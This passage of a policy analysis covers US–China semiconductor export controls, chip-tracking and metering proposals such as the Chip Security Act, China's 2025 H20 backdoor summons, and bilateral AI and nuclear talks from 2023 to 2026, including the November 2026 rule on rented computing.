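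Arms-control proposals would use much the same equipment for mutual verification. The Commerce Department could use a ping to learn that a chip has left Malaysia, and a joint inspectorate could use one to check that a declared data centre still contains the declared chips. The two uses differ mostly in who receives the location data and whether both sides' chips are tracked.

Metering is harder to make acceptable. A metered chip stops working unless someone renews its allowance, so it has, in effect, an off switch, which is Ansari's term for the design. A joint body could issue the allowances to enforce a treaty, but if Washington issued them, an American official could disable Chinese data centres during a crisis over Taiwan. Even if the stated reasons for metering were sincere, Beijing would have to trust whoever held the signing keys.

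The bill as introduced gave Chinese lawyers good reason to doubt that tracking would be used only against smuggling. It required the Commerce Department to study ways to check workloads and to change how illegally acquired chips function. Officials could then add further devices to serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" they considered appropriate.

The history of Fleet Intelligence supports the same doubt. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips. Less than a year later, Nvidia told overseas cloud companies to use it to verify chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). In the later announcement, Jensen Huang, by then back as Nvidia's chief executive, said that protecting American national security was a core priority. He was about to testify before the Senate, but Chinese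 customers could also read the statement.

### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20 chip. Washington had agreed two weeks earlier to let the company resume selling it in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

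Chinese officials themselves linked their summons of Nvidia to American legislation. They said in their statement that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry location tracking. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took this as an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act. The officials also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were mature. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, also mentioned the lawmakers' demands.

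Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control, according to DW. The regulator did not cite a test of an H20 among its stated grounds. The bill was not law, and its tracking requirement would have taken effect only within 180 days of enactment, so it could not have caused a flaw in chips already on sale, though it gave more reason to worry about the next generation.

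The regulator's claim about location has held up fairly well, though. Fleet Intelligence and Foster's account both suggest that Nvidia could estimate where its chips were, and the company's denial concerned remote access and control. Neither Fleet Intelligence nor Foster's account shows that Nvidia could shut down an H20 remotely or had hidden anything in the chip.

The regulator may have had other motives. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, notes that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm, and Beijing already wanted companies to buy Chinese processors. But officials chose tracking as their public reason, so they evidently expected Chinese buyers to find it convincing.

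Supporters of the American bill have since tried to answer the charge. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. The clause it quotes is weaker. It says only that the act may not be read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's function. The May 2025 text contained no such clause. A flat prohibition would be a better assurance, though a later Congress could repeal it.

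Some American objections resemble the Chinese ones. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location verification would create new weaknesses in the chips and the systems that depend on them, both in the United States and in allied countries. A Chinese engineer could therefore share the worry without any instruction from the Party, though this does not make Beijing's complaint sincere.

### Whether restrictions should come first

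Some advocates of a treaty see the existing restrictions as its foundation. Haydn Belfield, whose proposal Ansari summarises, calls the American controls of 2022 and 2023 "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". He would add a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If the agreement closely followed the nuclear treaty, states that accepted limits and inspections would gain access to good chips. They would have little incentive to join if they could get the chips anyway, so the restrictions would have to stay in place for outsiders.

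Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the great powers to deter each other from racing to build superintelligence mainly by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They see chip tracking chiefly as a way to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, a goal they think Beijing shares. On their argument, China has a reason to cooperate on tracking even if it doubts American promises about trade.

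The opposing worry is that restrictions persuade Beijing to treat any chip regime as containment. Two 2026 critiques support only parts of this argument. Chatham House criticizes the Biden and Trump administrations for seeing advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with, and says that frequent policy changes leave even allies unsure what to expect. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push China into one. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which suggests to them that it has not consistently been racing.

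The H20 summons is more direct evidence that the worry is justified. Chinese officials told the public that a proposal its sponsors described as an anti-smuggling measure was a danger to Chinese users. This would make it awkward for them to accept similar devices under a treaty, but not impossible. Moscow rejected intrusive inspections for decades before accepting them in 1987.

Beijing held back most of the H200s that Chinese companies wanted, which weakens the argument that chip restrictions give Washington leverage. The restrictions therefore gave Washington more influence over ByteDance than over the officials who would negotiate a treaty.

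Chip tracking could also cover a shrinking share of China's new supply. According to estimates for 2026, Nvidia sold China perhaps 80,000 H200s, while Chinese factories were expected to make somewhat under half a million comparable chips. A tracking system limited to Nvidia's legal sales would have covered roughly a sixth of this combined supply. Smuggled chips would lower the share further, and only Beijing could order Huawei to fit trackers.

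Nuclear history supports neither side fully. The United States began by denying other countries nuclear technology, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped it sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs by December 1953, when President Eisenhower offered peaceful technology under inspection in his Atoms for Peace proposal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and the main supplier countries coordinated their export lists only after that. Denial alone did not bring other states into a regime. The offer of technology helped, though it also helped some weapons programmes.

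### Offers to lift the restrictions

An assurance works only if Beijing can meet the demand attached to it and count on the relief it promises. The bills before Congress in December 2026 do poorly by that standard. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The ban might then end regardless of what China had done. This gives Beijing a reason to wait and build its own chips, but no reason to accept inspections.

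The same package would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Congress could then stop a president from delivering chips promised in return for inspections, which is an example of Pauly's spoiler problem. Congress could also pass a statute guaranteeing licences to inspected civilian buyers. Because the statute would bind later presidents, it would be worth more to Beijing than a promise made at a summit.

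The Chip Security Act comes closer to an offer. Its sponsors wrote that better detection of smuggling would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to international partners. The bill would also have Commerce officials recommend each year how to relax controls for countries that receive chips with approved devices. That clause excludes no country, so officials could in principle recommend access for China. But the bill would not oblige them to give China anything in return for accepting the devices, and its stated purposes refer to allies and partners.

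The January 2026 conditions on H200 sales tied access to disclosure of users, but they applied to individual sales and included no promise about later chips. Of the proposals discussed here, the Secure Chips Agreement comes closest to exchanging lasting access for lasting limits, but it is a scholar's proposal that no government has offered.

### What would separate a shared regime from a ban

Three terms would show Beijing more clearly than any preamble whether Washington meant chip tracking as a non-proliferation measure. The middle column below describes the Chip Security Act as introduced.

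| Term | Chip Security Act | A shared regime |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries | Covers large clusters in the United States and China alike |
| Conditions for access | Officials may recommend relaxing controls | Any buyer who passes a published test gets a licence |
| Inspection | Commerce Department holds the records | A joint body holds them, and both sides can examine the devices |

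Reciprocity would be the hardest commitment for Washington to fake, because a government that only wanted to hold China back would be most reluctant to let outsiders meter data centres in Virginia. A sincere government might also be reluctant, because American laboratories would fear for their secrets. Vaynman and Volpe describe this transparency problem. Engineers could at most design devices that reveal total computing use without revealing the work itself.

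Conditions for access matter most to companies such as Alibaba, a mostly civilian business on the Pentagon's list. A published test for access would have to make clear whether such a company could ever qualify. If it could not, Beijing would see little difference between "non-proliferation" and the presumption of denial it faced in 2022.

Shared inspection would have to begin with the device's design, since neither side would trust hardware that only the other had examined. Ansari notes that the engineers behind the guarantee processor recommend open-source security designs, which Chinese specialists could study. Ansari also argues that the devices need not resist every attack as long as they show evidence of tampering, as IAEA seals do. The agreement would have to specify who investigates a broken seal.

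China's status under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adds a difficulty. China joined in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which keep their arsenals and are exempt from the full inspections that other members must accept. A chip agreement that let the United States keep its largest clusters out of view while inspectors counted China's would put China in the position of those other members.

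## US–China talks on AI and nuclear weapons, 2023–2026

American and Chinese officials are not known to have discussed a chip agreement of that kind, but they have met regularly since 2023 to talk about AI and nuclear weapons. Over the same period, the United States tightened its chip controls, loosened them and tightened them again. The meetings help show whether the controls kept China out of talks, and whether the official reason for them made any difference.

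### Woodside and Geneva

On 6 November 2023, three weeks after BIS announced the first extension of its chip controls, American and Chinese arms-control officials met in Washington for their first nuclear consultations in nearly five years. The Americans asked Beijing to be more open about its growing arsenal and suggested ways to reduce the risk of war. Nine days later Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. They agreed to hold government talks on AI and to restore military contacts that Beijing had cut in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

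Biden and Xi both raised technology controls at Woodside. In the Chinese government's account, Xi said that stifling Chinese technology was a way to contain China's development and deprive its people of their right to develop. The White House said Biden had defended the controls as necessary for national security and promised not to limit trade and investment unduly. The two leaders agreed to the AI talks despite disagreeing about the purpose of the controls. The extended controls took effect two days after the summit, on a date BIS had already announced.

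The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In a phone call six weeks earlier, Xi had warned Biden that China would not "sit back and watch" if Washington kept holding back China's high-tech industry. American officials told reporters before the meeting that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the foreign ministry official responsible for North America, led the Chinese one.

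Chinese officials said afterwards that they had objected sternly to American restrictions on AI, and the White House said its delegates had raised China's misuse of the technology. Neither government announced an agreement. The timing was poor. A week earlier, Washington had cancelled some companies' licences to sell chips to Huawei, and on the day of the meeting Biden announced that he would double the tariff on Chinese semiconductors. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August, the two governments spoke of holding a second round, but they had not held it when Biden left office.

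### The suspension of nuclear consultations

On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it had put off talks on a new round of arms-control consultations. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had damaged political trust, and did not give the chip controls as a reason. Bloomberg reported the same day that Washington was considering a tougher use of the foreign direct product rule against companies that supplied Chinese chipmakers, so Chinese officials could have cited a new grievance over chips.

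Beijing's stated reason for the suspension may not have been its real one. American officials had complained for months that Beijing was not engaging with their November proposals, and China has long argued that countries with much larger arsenals should reduce theirs first. Blaming Taiwan rather than chips also put the responsibility on Washington and avoided suggesting that the controls were hurting China. The suspension is therefore only weak evidence that chips played no part. It does show that Beijing was willing to withhold nuclear talks as a punishment, and that it chose not to cite chips publicly as the reason.

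Officially, the earlier interruptions, over Pelosi's visit in 2022 and the balloon in 2023, also had nothing to do with chips. A different US restriction did openly block a meeting in June 2023, when China refused to let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, hold talks with the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, while Li remained under sanctions that Washington had imposed in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. Unlike chip controls, those sanctions applied to the negotiator himself, so sending Li would have looked like accepting them.

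### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, and each government stated in its own account of the meeting that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, overstates this by calling it a joint statement that went further than anything else Washington and Beijing had settled together in 15 years. The two governments had announced climate targets together in 2014. The nuclear commitment was also easy for Washington, which had already made it publicly with Britain and France in 2022.

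Xi again complained about chips, criticising the "small yard, high fence" policy, and Biden repeated his promise to protect national security without unduly limiting trade. Beijing did not withdraw the commitment on nuclear weapons when BIS extended the chip controls again sixteen days later.

### From South Korea to Washington

When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, they discussed chips as part of a trade bargain. Trump said afterwards that they had talked about Nvidia's sales, but not about its best processors, Blackwell. Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation. Shortly before the meeting, Trump had made nuclear arms control harder to discuss by announcing that he had ordered the Pentagon to resume testing nuclear weapons.

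The two leaders met three more times in 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they discussed AI safety, but the US trade representative said they did not discuss chip controls. They also began to describe their countries' ties as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms-control specialists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither nuclear power would gain by striking first, but Chinese officials use it more broadly, to include trade, Taiwan and technology.

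The Washington summit in September went further on AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes it as the first time the leaders had jointly addressed warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", and Xi called for keeping it under human control. According to the official list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

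Beijing's list does not mention chips. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House announced an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", which Beijing's list also omits. This difference is trivial, but it shows that each government chose what to include. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

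Two days after Beijing published its list, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said China was willing to continue the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S.* (2026). He also said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) cites a White House statement that the group would meet by November. Neither government seems to have announced a meeting by early December, so it is unclear whether one took place.

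### Megaspeed and the rule on rented computing

In mid-November BIS issued its rule on rented computing, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented out their computing power. American officials suspected that some of its chips had reached China and that one of its executives was a Chinese spy.

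*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) describes what is known about the warnings. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped supplying the company in June. BIS had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent Nvidia the formal letter that requires a seller to get a licence for a particular customer. In an 11-hour interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang conceded that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees. Huang said in his prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

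This gave Washington's stated reason, stopping circumvention, more support than a general claim about military use would have had. But Washington waited more than a year and then wrote a rule for whole countries, when it could have listed Megaspeed in 2025 if that company had been its only worry. Besides the limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, BIS now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for buyers with headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

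BIS said in its press release, which did not name China, that the rule would bring protections for remote access into line with existing controls on shipping chips. That fits the evasion reason fairly well, since the rule closes a route to chips that BIS already controlled. But calling the practice circumvention assumes that renting chips abroad was already improper. Many companies had treated such rentals as lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deals "contestable".

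The size of the threshold suggests that the rule also aims to slow China's AI companies. A data centre can provide its Chinese customers with a combined total of about 760 H200s' worth of computing without a licence. At 40 percent of full speed, 760 H200s would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. That many chips would be very useful to a weapons laboratory running simulations, but not to a company training a leading AI model. The limit is thus better suited to slowing AI companies than to keeping computing power from China's armed forces. However, Washington might have chosen it as the lowest threshold it thought it could enforce without burdening every small cloud customer.

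### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials responded on 17 November, before the rule took effect. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries. He said they went against the two sides' common understandings. That evening MOFCOM accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. Neither statement addressed the claim that companies were evading existing rules, or mentioned Megaspeed.

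It is unclear which common understandings Guo meant, since nothing in Beijing's list of the September outcomes directly concerns chips. The closest item extends the results of trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, which included Washington's suspension of its rule on affiliates of listed companies. Beijing could argue that the new rule restores part of the suspended one, because the new rule covers any company with a Chinese parent. That argument is an inference from the two rules, and Chinese officials have not made it publicly.

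MOFCOM also complained that Washington had broken understandings between the two leaders themselves. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) translates the phrase as the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state". This wording let Beijing condemn the rule without accusing Trump of bad faith, two days before Xi received him. BIS had made it easier to separate Trump from the rule by announcing that other officials had written it. Moscow had similarly distinguished between Congress and the White House in 1975.

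The ministry asked for consultations and threatened countermeasures only if Washington insisted on going its own way. It then extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium and other materials to American buyers. By early December Beijing had not openly retaliated.

### What Shenzhen produced in writing

The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour of friendly talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence. Neither Xinhua account mentions chips or military AI.

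The account of the agreement on military AI comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing its target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

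Bessent's account is still plausible. Only a month earlier, Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's arms-control chief, had listed human control among China's principles for military AI, and Pentagon policy already requires human judgement over the use of force. But Bessent's account is less certain than the Lima commitment, which both governments put in writing, though it covered only nuclear weapons.

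| Subject | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A communication channel and a dialogue, announced by both governments in September | None |
| General AI safety | Xi's call for human control, in the Chinese account of Shenzhen | Trump: he and Xi agreed that guardrails are good |
| Military AI | Human control over nuclear use, in both governments' accounts of Lima | Bessent: human involvement in military decisions more generally |
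| Nuclear risks | A three-way dialogue with Russia, without a date | Trump: giving up nuclear weapons is "not an easy thing to do" |
| Chip controls | No agreement | US trade representative: they did not come up in Beijing in May |

The nuclear dialogue comes from a declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin that afternoon. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence China had already endorsed in January 2022 with the four other recognised nuclear powers. The promise of a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks was more useful, because Beijing had suspended its consultations with Washington more than two years earlier.

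Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the leaders did not announce talks on reducing arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had expired in February, and Trump wanted a replacement that included China. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. Equal limits would either require very deep American and Russian cuts or leave China free to keep building. Beijing objected to three-way reductions because of this gap long before the chip controls.

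### Whether the controls blocked the talks

The chip controls do not seem to have blocked any of these meetings. Soviet delegates similarly opened strategic arms talks in 1982, a week after Reagan extended his pipeline sanctions. The US and China had other reasons to meet. Xi was hosting an international summit in Shenzhen and wanted a stable trade relationship, and Trump wanted a success after his party's losses in the midterm elections.

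The controls more plausibly delayed talks. After Geneva, the governments took nearly two and a half years to agree to establish a standing AI dialogue. Washington had excluded the controls, the subject Beijing cared about most, from the first meeting, which gave Chinese officials less reason to arrange another. But the American election, the change of administration and the tariff war of 2025 would probably have delayed the dialogue anyway, and Trump showed little interest in agreements on AI safety before 2026. The nuclear consultations also stalled, although chips were not part of them.

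The strongest effect was probably on the content of the talks. Nothing the two governments have agreed on AI since 2023 requires either of them to count chips, disclose training runs or admit inspectors. The China Focus essay estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier of AI, few enough that the governments could realistically agree on outside audits of training runs above a certain size.

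Chip controls are meant to slow these same companies, and BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. An auditor who measured one of their training runs would learn how many chips it used and could ask where they came from. If a laboratory had rented chips in Malaysia or bought smuggled ones, an honest answer would help Washington tighten its controls. The controls therefore make a safety audit riskier for Chinese companies, and the November rule increased that risk. Pauly lists this among the reasons a target may expect punishment even if it complies.

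The chip controls are only one of several reasons the agreements are modest. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's opposition to international rules on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and American companies would also resist audits. China has been reluctant to accept intrusive inspections of its nuclear forces. Removing the chip controls would not by itself produce an agreement on audits, though it would give Chinese laboratories less to hide.

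### Whether the stated reason made a difference

Washington gave a different mix of reasons for each of its main restrictions, so their aftermaths offer a rough comparison.

| Restriction | Main reasons given | Beijing's first response | Next leaders' meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Military modernisation, surveillance | "Technological bullying"; WTO case two months later | Bali, 38 days later |
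| October 2023 | The same, plus closing loopholes | Firm opposition | Woodside, 29 days later |
| December 2024 | Military use; impairing China's chip industry | Ban on several mineral exports to the United States the next day | South Korea, almost 11 months later |
| November 2026 | Stopping circumvention | "Economic coercion"; conditional threat | Shenzhen, three days later |

After the United States gave an openly hostile reason for its chip restrictions in December 2024, China retaliated faster than it had before, and the longest gap between meetings followed. This fits the idea that stated reasons matter, but there are other explanations. The American presidency changed hands seven weeks later, which accounts for much of the gap, and China had just brought in the regulations it used to retaliate, which may explain the speed.

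The other cases suggest that giving a narrower reason gained Washington little. Officials in Beijing accused it of overstretching national security in 2022, when the stated concern was nuclear weapons design, and again in 2026, when the stated concern was companies that evaded the rules. They did not publicly deny the evasion, offer to help stop smuggling or ask for exemptions for inspected customers, as they could have if they had taken the evasion reason seriously. Washington does not seem to have offered to work with Beijing against smuggling, as a government worried mainly about evasion might have.

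Beijing's mild response in 2026 is better explained by what it stood to lose. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports analysts' view that Trump gained little from the year's three summits while Xi strengthened his position. Retaliating just before the third would have put a good arrangement at risk. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang, 2026) still quoted Chinese observers on the improving relationship two days after the rule took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), however, cited analysts who expected the chip restrictions to test the détente.

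American officials also gave Beijing little chance to judge the evasion reason by itself. When Bessent described the military AI agreement in an interview, he also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with this competition. A Chinese official who heard both remarks could accept that Washington wanted human control of weapons and still believe that it wanted to hold back Chinese AI.

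Beijing will soon have several opportunities to retaliate. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. China's suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth rules ends on 10 January 2027, and its suspension of the ban on gallium and other materials ends on 27 January. Both dates fall before the American deadline for existing data centres on 17 February, so Beijing could let either suspension lapse to press for changes to the rule while those data centres are still serving Chinese customers.
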